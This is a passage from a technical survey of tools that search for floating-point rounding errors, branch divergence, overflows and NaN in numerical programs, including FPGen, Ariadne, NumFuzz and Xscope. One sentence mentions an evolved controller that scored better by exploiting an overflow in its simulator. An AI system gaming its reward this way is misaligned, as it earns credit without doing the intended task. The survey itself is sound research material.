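The two papers report very different results for FPCC on programs with more than one input. Yi and colleagues tested it on 21 programs with between 4 and 32 inputs, including sums, matrix routines and statistical functions. It found significant errors in 17 of them within 100 seconds per program. FPGen, a tool that uses symbolic execution, found them in nine, with two hours per program. Tan and colleagues tested FPCC on 18 GSL functions with two inputs, again for 100 seconds each, and it found nothing. MGDE found nine bugs in four of these functions and took 0.64 seconds on average.

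Cancellation is easy to produce in a sum of 32 numbers because a great many combinations add up to nearly zero. Tan and colleagues left out the 21 programs for this reason, saying that errors in them are easy to generate and of limited practical value. In a two-input library function, by contrast, the inputs that cause large errors may lie along a few thin curves. FPCC also has far more intervals to consider with two inputs, since its roughly 320 intervals per input form about 100,000 pairs.

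The test conditions also put FPCC at a disadvantage. It has no general interface for functions with several inputs, so Tan and colleagues copied the GSL code into its framework and kept the original settings. They acknowledge that FPCC may not have performed as well as it could have as a result. FPCC's intervals are also designed for floating-point numbers, but two of the four functions in which MGDE found bugs, the Bessel functions Jₙ and Yₙ, take an integer as one input.

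FPCC's lead over FPGen is also uncertain. *Efficient Generation of Error-Inducing Floating-Point Inputs via Symbolic Execution* (Guo and Rubio-González, 2020) reports that FPGen exposed errors in 20 of the same 21 programs. The threshold probably explains the difference. In Yi and colleagues' results, FPGen found a nonzero error in exactly 20 programs, but only nine of these errors exceed 0.1%. Three more lie between 0.019% and 0.09%. FPCC's advantage is clearest on programs such as QR factorization, where it found a relative error of 1 and FPGen found one of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. On four programs, including LU factorization, FPGen found the larger error.

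## FPGen, divergence detection and an N-body program: arrays and simulation code

Most of the searches described so far work on functions of one or two numbers. Scientific programs usually take whole arrays and process them with loops and branches. Every extra input multiplies the combinations a search might have to try, and every pass through a loop adds operations that can introduce error. At a branch, a tiny rounding error can change which code the program runs next.

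### How FPGen turns error search into a coverage problem

Guo and Rubio-González designed FPGen for programs with array inputs. They start with a program that adds −98, −1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, 98 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ in that order. Doubles near 98 are 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart, so the first addition rounds away the second number and gives −98. Adding 98 gives 0, and the program returns 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. The exact sum is −10⁻¹⁶, so the relative error is 12. Compensated summation, which carries the rounding error of each addition over to the next, returns the same wrong answer because the correction is lost when the program adds it to 98.

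Two things went wrong here. One addition lost a small number, and a later one cancelled the large numbers and exposed the loss. FPGen inserts checks for both after selected additions and subtractions:

- Precision loss: the exponents of the two operands differ by at least 32, so the operation discards at least 32 binary digits of the smaller operand.
- Cancellation: the exponent of the result is at least 40 below that of the larger operand.

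The checks only compare exponents, so they don't require running the program at higher precision. FPGen writes them into the program as a branch with three outcomes: precision loss, cancellation or neither. An input that triggers precision loss at one addition and cancellation at a later one is likely to cause a large error. FPGen can find such inputs with a method that software testers already use to reach every branch of a program.

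This method, symbolic execution, runs the program with symbols in place of input values and follows both sides of every branch, collecting the conditions that lead to each side. An SMT solver then looks for numbers that satisfy those conditions. In the four-number example, the solver would have to find numbers for which the first addition loses precision and the second cancels.

The number of paths grows very quickly. A sum of 32 numbers takes 31 additions, and three outcomes for each would give up to 3³¹ paths, or about 600 trillion. FPGen therefore checks only some passes through a loop, and it solves for only some of the inputs:

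1. Draw random inputs for 10 or 20 minutes and keep the one with the largest error. The summation programs skip this step.
2. Divide the input values into two groups so that the two operands of an operation fall into different groups. For a product of two matrices, each matrix is one group. Fix one group at the values from step 1.
3. Run symbolic execution on the other group. If it reaches no error within a time limit of 30 to 55 minutes, fix a random half of these values too and try again.
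4. Run the original program and a higher-precision version on every input that the solver finds, and record the error.
5. Choose a different set of values to solve for, and repeat until the time is up.

Fixing one operand does little to hinder the search, because the solver can make x + y cancel by finding a y close to −x, whatever x is. For the product of a matrix and a vector, FPGen found its largest error while solving for only 2 of the 20 input values.

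### FPGen's results

Guo and Rubio-González tested FPGen on 21 programs. Three add up 32 numbers. Nine are vector and matrix routines from the Meschach library, with vectors of length four and 4 × 4 matrices. The other nine are statistical routines from GSL that take four data values and four weights. All inputs lay between −100 and 100, and each tool had two hours per program. The table gives the largest relative errors for ten of the programs. Researchers have since used this benchmark to test language models.

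| Program | Random testing | S3FP | FPGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive sum (adds one at a time) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Compensated sum | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Dot product | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Matrix times vector | 0 | 0 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LU factorization | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Weighted mean | 9.4 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 |
| Weighted variance (wvariance) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.076 |
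| Weighted variance (wvariance-w) | 8.0 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Weighted skewness | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.032 | 25.7 |
| Weighted kurtosis | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² |

FPGen found the largest error in 15 of the 21 programs and S3FP in three. In the remaining three, no tool found more than ordinary rounding error. FPGen found errors above 0.1% in nine programs, S3FP in one and random testing in none. KLEE-Float, the symbolic execution tool on which FPGen is built, found no error in any program without the checks that FPGen adds, so FPGen's success depends on them.

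S3FP's three wins were on wvariance-w, its square root (the standard deviation) and the kurtosis. Guo and Rubio-González explain that FPGen's symbolic execution did not reach an error path in these programs within two hours. In programs where it did, FPGen needed few inputs. On the compensated sum, it tried 547, while S3FP tried 550,000.

S3FP's zeros occur because almost every random array gives an exact sum. Its 32-bit inputs have 24 binary digits, but these programs calculate with 53, so a sum of 32 such numbers between −100 and 100 is exact unless one of them is within about 4 × 10⁻⁶ of zero. Only about one random array in 800,000 contains such a number. When every candidate has an error of zero, Binary Guided Random Testing has no basis for choosing which ranges to keep. The same search did find large errors on a similar sum in Chiang and colleagues' single-precision tests. The comparison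 therefore shows only that S3FP has trouble when most inputs cause no error, not that it cannot handle arrays.

Other choices also favoured FPGen. Guo and Rubio-González ran S3FP with its default settings, so each set of ranges was tested with a single random input. They chose FPGen's thresholds of 32 and 40 using the three summation programs, which were also in the test. For programs that return an array or matrix, they used the largest error in any element for FPGen, but S3FP searched for an error in only one element. They report that FPGen's errors were over two orders of magnitude larger on average, but this compares FPGen's average over 20 programs with S3FP's over the 13 in which S3FP found an error. On those 13 programs alone, FPGen's errors were typically about 20 times as large.

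The exact size of the errors FPGen finds is also uncertain. For the 18 library routines, the reference value came from 80-bit arithmetic, which has only 11 more binary digits than double precision, while FPGen looks for inputs that lose 32 or 40 binary digits.

None of these programs had more than 32 input values, whereas S3FP has handled over a million. Symbolic execution is slow even at the smaller size. On the QR factorization of a 4 × 4 matrix, KLEE-Float took almost two and a half hours to produce 24 inputs. FPGen's users also have to specify where the checks go, and in these experiments the checks were only in the core loops.

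### When rounding changes a decision

FPGen and S3FP measure how far a number is from its exact value. In code with branches, rounding can also send the program down a different path from the one it would take in exact arithmetic. *Practical Floating-Point Divergence Detection* (2015) calls this divergence, and its definition covers any discrete output that differs from the exact one, such as the number of corners of a polygon. Program verification researchers use the term "unstable test" for a branch condition whose outcome rounding can change, as in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018).

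A small collision test shows how this happens. Suppose a simulated ball must stay above a sloping floor that passes through the points (12, 12) and (24, 24). With the ball at (x, y), a standard formula for deciding on which side of a line a point lies is

s = (12 − x)(24 − y) − (12 − y)(24 − x)

In exact arithmetic this equals 12(y − x), which is positive above the line y = x and negative below it. In *Classroom Examples of Robustness Problems in Geometric Computations*, Kettner, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2006) evaluated the formula in double precision on a grid of 65,536 points next to (0.5, 0.5), each one floating-point number away from its neighbours. The computed boundary was jagged instead of the fairly straight band of zeros they had expected along the line, and some points were placed on the wrong side.

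One of these points is x = 0.5 + 44u, y = 0.5 + 52u, where u = 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The ball is 8u above the floor.

| Quantity | Exact value | Computed value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 − x | 11.5 − 44u | 11.5 − 48u | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 24 − y | 23.5 − 52u | 23.5 − 64u | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| First product | 270.25 − 1632u | 270.25 − 2048u | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 12 − y | 11.5 − 52u | 11.5 − 48u | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
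| 24 − x | 23.5 − 44u | 23.5 − 32u | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Second product | 270.25 − 1728u | 270.25 − 1536u | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| s | 96u | −512u | 6.3 |

Doubles between 8 and 16 are 16u apart, those between 16 and 32 are 32u apart, and those near 270 are 512u apart. Each operation rounds to the nearest double, and both products are correct to about one part in 10¹⁶. But their difference has the wrong sign, so the program treats the ball as below the floor. If it then reverses the ball's velocity, the velocity is off by 200%.

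The mistake may not matter much here, because a ball that close to the floor would probably hit it in the next step anyway. Other algorithms work correctly only if their decisions are consistent with one another. Kettner and colleagues studied a program that finds the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex polygon that contains them all. It adds the points one at a time and uses the side-of-line test to determine which edges of the polygon face the new point. If the point is outside the polygon, at least one edge should face it, and the edges that do should form an unbroken chain. Rounding errors can break both rules. In their examples, the program left out a point that was clearly a corner, returned polygons with large dents, and in some cases never stopped. Extended precision with a 64-bit significand reduced the number of misclassified points, but the boundary remained irregular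 enough to cause such failures.

### Two searches for divergence

In 2015 Chiang, Gopalakrishnan and Rakamarić, in *Practical Floating-point Divergence Detection*, presented two search methods for different types of program.

Abstract binary search is for programs whose output the user can reduce to a discrete value, such as the number of corners. It starts with two random inputs for which the program gives different, correct discrete values. It then runs the program in ordinary and high precision on the midpoint of the two inputs, averaging each input value separately, and continues with further midpoints. The exact answer must change somewhere between the two starting inputs, and rounding can alter the decision only close to such a change. If one ball starts above the floor and another below it, 0.1 apart, about 47 halvings lead to positions less than 10⁻¹⁵ from the floor, which is closer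 than random draws would almost ever come. If the search runs out of midpoints without finding a divergence, it restarts with a new random seed.

Guided random testing is for programs whose output must satisfy certain inequalities. The variance of a set of numbers, for example, can't be negative, but a program that subtracts the square of the mean from the mean of the squares can return a negative value. The testing method uses S3FP to find inputs that cause a large error in one term of the inequality. Chiang and colleagues found that such inputs usually also caused the output to violate the inequality.

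The table shows how many inputs each method tried before it found a divergence. Random testing found none in a million tries on any of these programs.

| Program | Input values | Method | Inputs tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 2,000 | Abstract binary search | 468 |
| Shortest path | 2,045 | Abstract binary search | 127 |
| 3D line and triangles | 18 | Abstract binary search | 624 |
| Two triangles | 12 | Abstract binary search | 386 |
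| Variance | 10,000 | Guided random testing | 610 |
| Prefix sum (running totals) | 8,192 | Guided random testing | 1,030 |
| Standard sorting | 10,000 | Guided random testing | 242 |
| Approximate sorting | 10,000 | Guided random testing | 20,600 |

The number of input values made little difference to abstract binary search. It searches along the straight line between two inputs, so the search is always one-dimensional. Larger programs may even be easier, since computing the convex hull of many points requires thousands of side-of-line tests, any of which can go wrong.

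These counts do not measure how serious the divergences were. It rarely matters whether a program treats a point on an almost straight edge as a corner, or which of two paths of nearly equal length it chooses. But a dented polygon or a negative variance may well cause a failure later in the program.

The user decides what counts as a divergence. According to the tool's documentation, both versions of the program must output a "signature", a list of whole numbers that represents the discrete result, and *S3FP* compares the two. If the signature is only the number of corners, the search will miss a polygon that has the right number of corners but one in the wrong place. The high-precision version runs separately and takes its own branches, so it can reveal wrong branches that FPDebug misses.

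Solvers can also search for inputs that cause wrong decisions. *Searching critical values for floating-point programs* (2015) describes a tool that computes a range that must contain a program's results, then looks for inputs that lead to the part of this range where rounding could change a decision. On programs with more than one input variable, it did better than generating and testing inputs. But *Practical Floating-Point Divergence Detection* notes that the solvers of the time could handle only very small programs with very short number formats.

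Another approach is to make the program detect doubtful cases. KB3D, a program that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft, has to decide whether a plane should turn left or right. It has been formally proved correct, but only for exact arithmetic. Boldo and Nguyen verified a modified version of the decision code that accounts for known bounds on the rounding error. This version can also return 0, but whenever it returns −1 or 1, the sign is correct. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) automates a similar idea. Its method transforms a program so that it either returns its usual result, when exact arithmetic would have taken the same path, or gives a warning. Collision tests like the one above also occur in simulators used to train AI agents, where a wrong decision can affect the reward.

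### The N-body program

A simulation combines all of these difficulties because it repeats its calculations over many time steps, feeding each result into the next. In 2021, Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues tried to check whole programs of this kind in *A Two-Phase Approach for Conditional Floating-Point Verification*. Their main example is a 108-line C program that calculates how three bodies move under gravity. Its 21 inputs are a mass, three position coordinates and three velocity components for each body. They wanted to find out whether the program could produce NaN, infinity or severe cancellation.

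None of the available tools could answer the whole question. Tools that prove limits on rounding error mostly work on a single function, but here the formula for the acceleration is inside several loops and function calls. Astrée, an industrial static analysis tool, can analyze large programs, but the only range it found for the formula's inputs was minus infinity to infinity. Solver-based tools cannot handle this much floating-point arithmetic. Tools that search for large rounding errors were built for small programs, except for FPDebug, whose code had not been kept up to date.

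Lohar and colleagues had some success with AFLGo, a fuzzer, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and checks for failures. With the input ranges they first chose, AFLGo found inputs that made the N-body program produce NaN or infinity. They then narrowed the ranges to avoid these values, and AFLGo found no more within an hour. This kind of search needs no reference value because NaN and infinity are visible in the result, whereas a number that has lost its correct digits through cancellation looks like any other.

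Their solution was to analyse only the "kernels", the short pieces of code that do most of the arithmetic. In the N-body program, one kernel computes the acceleration that body j causes in body i:

a + (g · mⱼ / |rᵢ − rⱼ|³) · (rⱼ − rᵢ)

Here a is the acceleration so far, g the gravitational constant, mⱼ the mass of body j, and rᵢ and rⱼ the two positions. To prove anything about such a formula, a static tool needs to know the range of values it receives. Lohar and colleagues obtained the ranges and then the proof in two phases:

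1. Use Astrée to calculate ranges that are sure to contain all the kernel's inputs. If these are infinite, run the whole program on many inputs and record the smallest and largest value that reaches the kernel.
2. Give these ranges to Daisy, a static analysis tool for small pieces of code, and let it try to prove that the kernel cannot produce NaN, infinity or severe cancellation. If Daisy warns of NaN or infinity, use CBMC, a solver-based tool, to look for a concrete example.

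Daisy reports cancellation if an operation could increase the relative error more than a thousandfold.

For the first phase, Lohar and colleagues built a guided fuzzer called Blossom. Whenever an input widens one of the recorded ranges, Blossom tries four more inputs close to it and one random input from anywhere. Blossom therefore maximizes the width of the ranges, which takes much less computation to measure than an error does. The table compares the average widths that three methods found.

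| Kernel | Random inputs | AFLGo | Blossom, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-body, first kernel | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| N-body, acceleration | 1.3 × 10⁴ | 8.5 × 10³ | 8.9 × 10⁶ |
| Linpack (linear equations) | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 4.4 × 10³ | 2.1 × 10²⁶⁹ |

In the N-body program, the guided search found ranges several hundred times wider than random inputs did. A likely reason is that few inputs bring two bodies close enough to accelerate each other enormously and fly far apart. In most of the other programs, all the methods found similar ranges.

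### What the analysis could guarantee

Daisy proved that the first N-body kernel was free of NaN, infinity and severe cancellation within the ranges Blossom had found. For the acceleration kernel it gave a warning, and CBMC found an example in which two bodies collide. If they are in exactly the same place, the distance between them is zero, so the division gives infinity, and multiplying infinity by the zero difference in position gives NaN. Lohar and colleagues inspected the code and concluded that such a collision could not occur with the starting conditions they had chosen. The analysis could not rule it out because it records one range for each coordinate, and the ranges of two bodies overlap even if they pass through the same region at different times.

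The full test covered 24 kernels in 11 programs of up to 2,187 lines. Daisy showed that 16 kernels could not produce NaN or infinity, and that 14 of those were also free of severe cancellation. The cancellation warnings for the other two were justified. CBMC's examples also revealed real faults, including a division by zero in Linpack when the input matrix has a zero on its diagonal.

Only three of the 16 proofs hold for every permitted input, because only those used ranges from Astrée. The other 13 assume that fuzzing found the full ranges. This assumption is weakest for the N-body program, where the width of the guided search's ranges varied by around 200% of the average over five runs. A longer or luckier run might find a value outside the range for which Daisy proved the kernel safe. Still, the proof covers every combination of values within that range, including many that were never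 tested.

The proofs also apply only to the kernels. Lohar and colleagues say they do not know how an error in a kernel affects the program's final result. In the N-body program, each time step starts from the rounded positions and velocities of the previous step, so small errors can grow even if every evaluation of the acceleration formula is accurate. Lohar and colleagues describe the method as a debugging aid and say it is unsuitable for certifying safety-critical systems.

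## Ariadne and Xscope: inputs that cause overflow, infinity and NaN

A search for floating-point exceptions needs no reference value, as the fuzzing of the N-body program showed. But an exception either occurs or does not, so until the first one occurs, a plain search cannot tell which inputs are closer to causing one. A search for large rounding errors can compare even harmless inputs, because every input has some rounding error, and continue from the one with the larger error.

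*NUMFUZZ* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with GSL's exprel_2, which computes 2(eˣ − 1 − x)/x². For x between about 709.09 and 709.78, eˣ fits in a double but twice eˣ does not, so the program returns infinity. At x = 709.447, the exact answer is about 5 × 10³⁰², well within range. Only about one random bit pattern in three million falls in this window. An ordinary fuzzer keeps an input for further changes if it reaches a new branch, but x = 0.5, 256 and 512 all take the same branch as 709.447. The fuzzer therefore discards 256 and 512, although they are closer to the window than 0.5.

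Even so, an optimizer can find an overflow by accident. At least one evolved controller scored better because a calculation in its simulator overflowed.

### Ariadne: solving for the exception

*Automatic Detection of Floating-Point Exceptions* (Barr, Vo and colleagues, 2013) introduced Ariadne, which calculates inputs that cause exceptions instead of approaching them step by step. Ariadne first adds an explicit check to every operation in the program. In the table, Ω is the largest double, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and λ is about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. Nonzero doubles closer to zero than λ are subnormal and have fewer significant digits.

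| Operation | Condition | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| x + y, x − y, x · y | size of the result above Ω | overflow |
| | size of the result between 0 and λ | underflow |
| x / y | x = 0 and y = 0 | invalid |
| | x ≠ 0 and y = 0 | division by zero |
| | \|x\| > \|y\| · Ω | overflow |
| | 0 < \|x\| < \|y\| · λ | underflow |
| √x | x < 0 | invalid |
| log x | x ≤ 0 | invalid |
| eˣ | x > log Ω, or x < log λ | overflow, or underflow |

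If a condition holds, the rewritten program reports the exception and stops. Each possible exception is now a branch, so symbolic execution can look for inputs that reach it. FPGen later used the same idea to look for inputs that cause cancellation.

Ariadne treats all the numbers as exact reals because solvers handle real arithmetic much better than floating-point arithmetic. Barr and colleagues argue that this does little harm. If one input triggers an exception, many of its neighbours usually do too, and at least one of them is likely to work in both kinds of arithmetic. The search then has these steps:

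1. Collect the conditions that lead to an exception branch and pass them to Z3, an SMT solver.
2. If Z3 cannot solve them, fix all but one of the variables at random values.
3. Find the roots of the remaining polynomials. Between two roots a polynomial keeps its sign, so each condition becomes a list of intervals, which Z3 can handle.
4. Replace the real solution with a neighbouring double that also satisfies the conditions.
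5. Run the original program on this input and report it only if the exception occurs.

The last step removes errors that come from ignoring rounding. For example, when x = Ω, x + 1 exceeds Ω in real arithmetic, but in double precision the sum rounds back to Ω without overflowing, so Ariadne drops the input.

For example, one of GSL's Bessel functions computes μ = 4ν² and later multiplies μ − 1 by μ − 9. For large ν the product is about 16ν⁴, which reaches the overflow limit at |ν| = 2²⁵⁵, or 5.789604 × 10⁷⁶. Ariadne reported an overflow at ν = −5.789604 × 10⁷⁶. It also found that μ underflows at ν = −7.458341 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵, which is harmless because the function then computes μ − 1 and μ − 9.

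The random value chosen in step 2 might rule out every solution. Barr and colleagues tested this risk on a 1% sample of the queries. Of those that had seemed unsolvable after one random choice, only 6% were solvable after 1,000 choices and 8% after a million. This supports their view that such conditions usually have either many solutions or none.

### Which of Ariadne's exceptions are bugs

Barr and colleagues ran Ariadne on 467 functions in GSL 1.14, including internal ones. It found 2,091 pairs of an input and a code location where that input causes an exception. Overflows and underflows made up 91.9%, and the rest were 44 divisions by zero and 125 invalid operations. Ariadne may have missed some divisions by zero, because the rewritten program stops at the first exception, and an underflow in a denominator can end the run before the division.

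Each of these exceptions occurs on the reported input, but the library may never use that input. According to a comment in the Bessel function above, x must be much larger than ν² + 1, but the input that causes the overflow has x = 2,468 and ν² above 10¹⁵³. Barr and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen functions by hand and classed nine exceptions as false positives, including all seven in two internal functions. They report a false positive rate of 12% (9 of 77), but the counts they list add up to 87, which gives a rate of 10%.

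Gough (2010), in *Potential Bugs?*, answered the group's first reports on behalf of GSL. Two Airy routines and two Bessel routines divide by zero at x = 0, but the library calls the Airy routines only with x above 1 or 2 and the Bessel routines only with x of at least 1,000. Gough accepted a harmless overflow in the Bessel function J₀ as a bug because it was avoidable. The code computes 32/y² − 1, and when y² overflows to infinity, the quotient becomes 0 and the code returns the correct result, −1. Writing (32/y)/y avoids the overflow.

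Barr and colleagues pick out avoidable cases automatically by repeating the calculation with exact fractions. If the final result fits in an ordinary double, a better formula may exist. By this test, 98 of 155 overflows and 180 of 217 underflows were potentially avoidable. The test does not check whether an exception makes the answer wrong, and the exception in J₀ does not.

A stricter criterion is that the function returns infinity or NaN while its status code indicates success. *Report floating-point exceptions and supply fix suggestions in 30 special functions* (Yi, 2020) used this criterion and a comparison against mpmath, and listed 30 functions in GSL 2.6 that needed repair.

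### Weak distance: turning an overflow into a minimum

Fu and Su (2019), in *Effective Floating-Point Analysis via Weak-Distance Minimization*, guide the search by measuring how far each input is from causing the event. A weak distance is a nonnegative function W of the program's input that is zero exactly on the inputs that trigger the event. An optimizer runs the program repeatedly, trying to find an input where W is zero. If the true minimum of W is above zero, no input triggers the event. However, a search that ends above zero doesn't prove this, because the optimizer may have got stuck before reaching the true minimum.

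To look for an overflow in a program that computes x², we can use the distance W(x), which is Ω − x² while x² is finite and 0 once it overflows. The last column of the table gives another possible distance, the base-2 logarithm of the number of doubles between x² and Ω.

| x | x² | W = Ω − x² | Distance in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.7976931349 × 10³⁰⁸ | 62.0 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 10²⁰⁰ | 1.7976931349 × 10³⁰⁸ | 60.5 |
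| 10¹⁵⁰ | 10³⁰⁰ | 1.7976931249 × 10³⁰⁸ | 56.8 |
| 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 1.69 × 10³⁰⁸ | 1.08 × 10³⁰⁷ | 48.9 |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁵⁴ | overflow | 0 | 0 |

Both functions are valid weak distances, but the first is hard to minimize. Neighbouring doubles near Ω are 2 × 10²⁹² apart, so Ω − x² rounds to Ω for every x below about 10¹⁴⁶. W is flat over that range and gives the optimizer no guidance. The second function, the distance in bits, falls steadily as x grows, even when x is small.

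Fu and Su's tool found overflows and inconsistencies in GSL, including two bugs that the developers confirmed. It runs the code, so it doesn't need a model of floating-point arithmetic.

The method can find a dangerous input even when there is only one. Fu, Verbeek and Ravindran (2025), in *Augmented Weak Distance for Fast and Accurate Bounds Checking*, give the example of a program that splits x into a whole part n and a fraction, adds the whole numbers from 1 to n and the fraction, and tests whether the total is 11. The only double that passes the test is x = 4.999999999999999, the last one before 5, where the total rounds up to 11. In exact arithmetic the total is never 11, because the whole numbers up to 4 add up to 10, the fraction is less than 1, and the whole numbers up to 5 add up to 15. The distance |total − 11| falls from 0.5 at x = 4.5 to 0.1 at x = 4.9, which leads the optimizer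 to this input.

But nested branches can mislead the optimizer. Suppose a program first tests whether day = 20 and then whether month = 10, and W is the squared difference at the last test reached. From day 1 and month 1, the optimizer moves to day 19, where W is 1. At day 20 the program reaches the second test and W jumps to (1 − 10)² = 81, so the optimizer turns back. Fu and colleagues fix this by adding 150 to the distance at the first test, so that W falls when the program reaches the second. They also search each path through the program separately. With these changes, the method solved all 40 problems in their benchmark and was on average 170 times faster than the solver-based tool CBMC, which also solved all 40. The task in each problem is to determine whether a program can reach a given comparison, so the benchmark does not directly measure how well the method finds overflows.

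### NumFuzz: distance as a guide for a fuzzer

Ma and colleagues use the distance in bits to guide their fuzzer, NumFuzz, which is unrelated to the tool of the same name for bounding rounding errors. NumFuzz adds checks like Ariadne's to the program and measures the distance to an exception at each operation. It keeps an input if it reaches a new branch or comes closer to an exception than any earlier input. In the exprel_2 example, it therefore keeps 256 and 512 and can continue from there to 709.447. NumFuzz also changes the sign, exponent and significand separately, whereas AFL, the fuzzer it is based on, treats an input as a string of bytes.

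| Exceptions found in 154 GSL functions | NumFuzz | AFL |
|---|---|---|
| Underflow | 182 | 59 |
| Overflow | 77 | 43 |
| Division by zero | 4 | 0 |
| Invalid operation | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 264 | 103 |

Each fuzzer had ten minutes per function. NumFuzz found more than twice as many exceptions as AFL, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the distance and how much from the better way of changing numbers. Ma and colleagues count six of the 264 as false positives because their inputs violate conditions stated in the source code.

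NumFuzz found only five divisions by zero and invalid operations, compared with Ariadne's 169. They tested different versions of GSL and count exceptions differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably the choice of functions. NumFuzz tested only functions that users can call directly, whereas Ariadne also tested internal functions on inputs they would never receive in practice.

### Xscope: searching a function without its source code

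Ariadne and NumFuzz have to insert checks into the program. This is impossible for many libraries that run on graphics processors (GPUs), because Nvidia does not publish their source code. Its GPUs also lack the status flags that ordinary processors set when an exception occurs. *Finding Inputs that Trigger Floating-Point Exceptions in GPUs via Bayesian Optimization* (Laguna and Gopalakrishnan, 2022) introduces Xscope for this situation. Xscope needs only the function's signature, which lists the types of its inputs and output. From this it generates a small program that calls the function, and it evaluates each input by the value returned.

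Xscope chooses its inputs by Bayesian optimization, a method for functions that are slow to run or whose formula is unknown. After every call, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far. This model, the surrogate, gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried input. The acquisition function combines the two into a score, and Xscope next tries the input with the best score. It uses settings that favour uncertain regions because the range of possible inputs is large.

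Xscope uses the function's own result as its objective. Maximizing it can lead to plus infinity and minimizing it to minus infinity. Subnormal results need a different objective because they lie in the middle of the range, next to zero. *Finding inputs that trigger floating-point exceptions in heterogeneous computing via Bayesian optimization* (Laguna, Tran and Gopalakrishnan, 2023) solves this with "function twisting". To find positive subnormal numbers, Xscope flips the sign of every negative result, replaces zero with 1, and minimizes the transformed result. The results 0.14, 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, 0 and −0.006 become 0.14, 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, 1 and 0.006, so the subnormal number is the smallest. Xscope has no objective for NaN and reports one only when a search happens to produce it.

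Bayesian optimization normally requires limits on the inputs. Xscope can search the whole range of doubles, but it finds more when it divides the range at points such as ±1, ±10 and ±10¹⁰ and searches each of the 19 intervals separately. With several inputs, it has to try combinations of intervals, which would take over 12 hours per function for four or more inputs. It can also vary only the exponent and keep the significand at 1.0, which takes fewer runs but usually finds less.

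### What Xscope found

Laguna and colleagues tested 58 functions from Nvidia's CUDA Math Library and 81 from Intel's library for ordinary processors, and found exceptions in about three quarters of them. Most of these exceptions are mathematically unavoidable. For example, the hyperbolic cosine of 4,350 is too large for a double, so infinity is the right answer. Xscope reported nine inputs for which the logarithm returns NaN, and nine of its 19 intervals lie below zero, where the logarithm has no real value. The number of inputs therefore partly reflects the number of intervals.

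Some of the results are wrong. For fabs, the absolute value function, Laguna and colleagues list two inputs that give a negative subnormal number, although an absolute value cannot be negative.

For nine inputs to each of the Bessel functions Y₀ and Y₁, the library on the Intel processor returned minus infinity and the one on the GPU returned NaN. A program that tests for only one of these values could behave differently on the GPU than on the Intel processor.

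Laguna and colleagues also compared Xscope with random sampling, using the same maximum number of samples for both. Xscope found more types of exception in most functions. *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection* (Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on two GPU libraries with 53 functions each.

| Library | Method | Overflow | Underflow | Infinity or NaN | Total | Average time |
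|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Math | Xscope | 8 | 8 | 12 | 28 | 8.7 s |
| | Random sampling | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 2.7 s |
| CUDA Thrust | Xscope | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 | 8.4 s |
| | Random sampling | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 3.4 s |

Xscope found more than twice as many exceptions as random sampling in the first library but took 3.2 times as long. In the second, it found only four more and took 2.5 times as long. Nobody has reported what random sampling would find given the same time. It is also unclear how much the surrogate contributes. Laguna and colleagues got similar results whether they allowed 5 or 30 samples per search, and they found exceptions in 44 functions with each of the three acquisition functions they tried. A surrogate can learn little from five samples, so much of the success may come from dividing the range into intervals.

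Xscope checks only the returned value, so it would miss the overflow in GSL's J₀, where the infinity disappears before the function returns. This is an advantage for finding wrong answers, but a developer who wants to remove every overflow needs a tool that checks intermediate results.

### Numerical faults in real GPU programs

Rathnasuriya and colleagues also studied which numerical faults developers encounter. They collected GitHub bug reports from 2020 to mid-2024, kept those that developers had closed, and classified 397 numerical bugs by cause.

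| Cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or wrong data type | 143 | 36% |
| Missing or faulty operator | 94 | 24% |
| Infinity or NaN | 48 | 12% |
| Rounding or approximation | 34 | 9% |
| Conversion between number types | 32 | 8% |
| Overflow or underflow | 31 | 8% |
| Differences between GPU models | 15 | 4% |

Only the 79 bugs in the infinity, NaN, overflow and underflow rows, about a fifth of the total, resemble what Xscope looks for, and it can't find some of these. In one, the array library CuPy multiplied 257 by 1 and returned 1, because it used an 8-bit integer type that can't hold 257. In another, the machine-learning library PyTorch returned NaN for the gradient of a simple norm at 0.0001. The program used a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the powers of 0.0001 in the calculation were too small for it to represent.

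Rounding errors may be more common than their small share of reported bugs suggests, because a slightly wrong number is easier to miss than a crash or an error message.

Exceptions occur in ordinary use. In *Design and Evaluation of GPU-FPX*, Li, Laguna and colleagues (2023) monitored 115 running GPU programs and found 22 exceptions that the programs did not handle. GPU-FPX works without source code, but it detects only the exceptions that the chosen inputs trigger.

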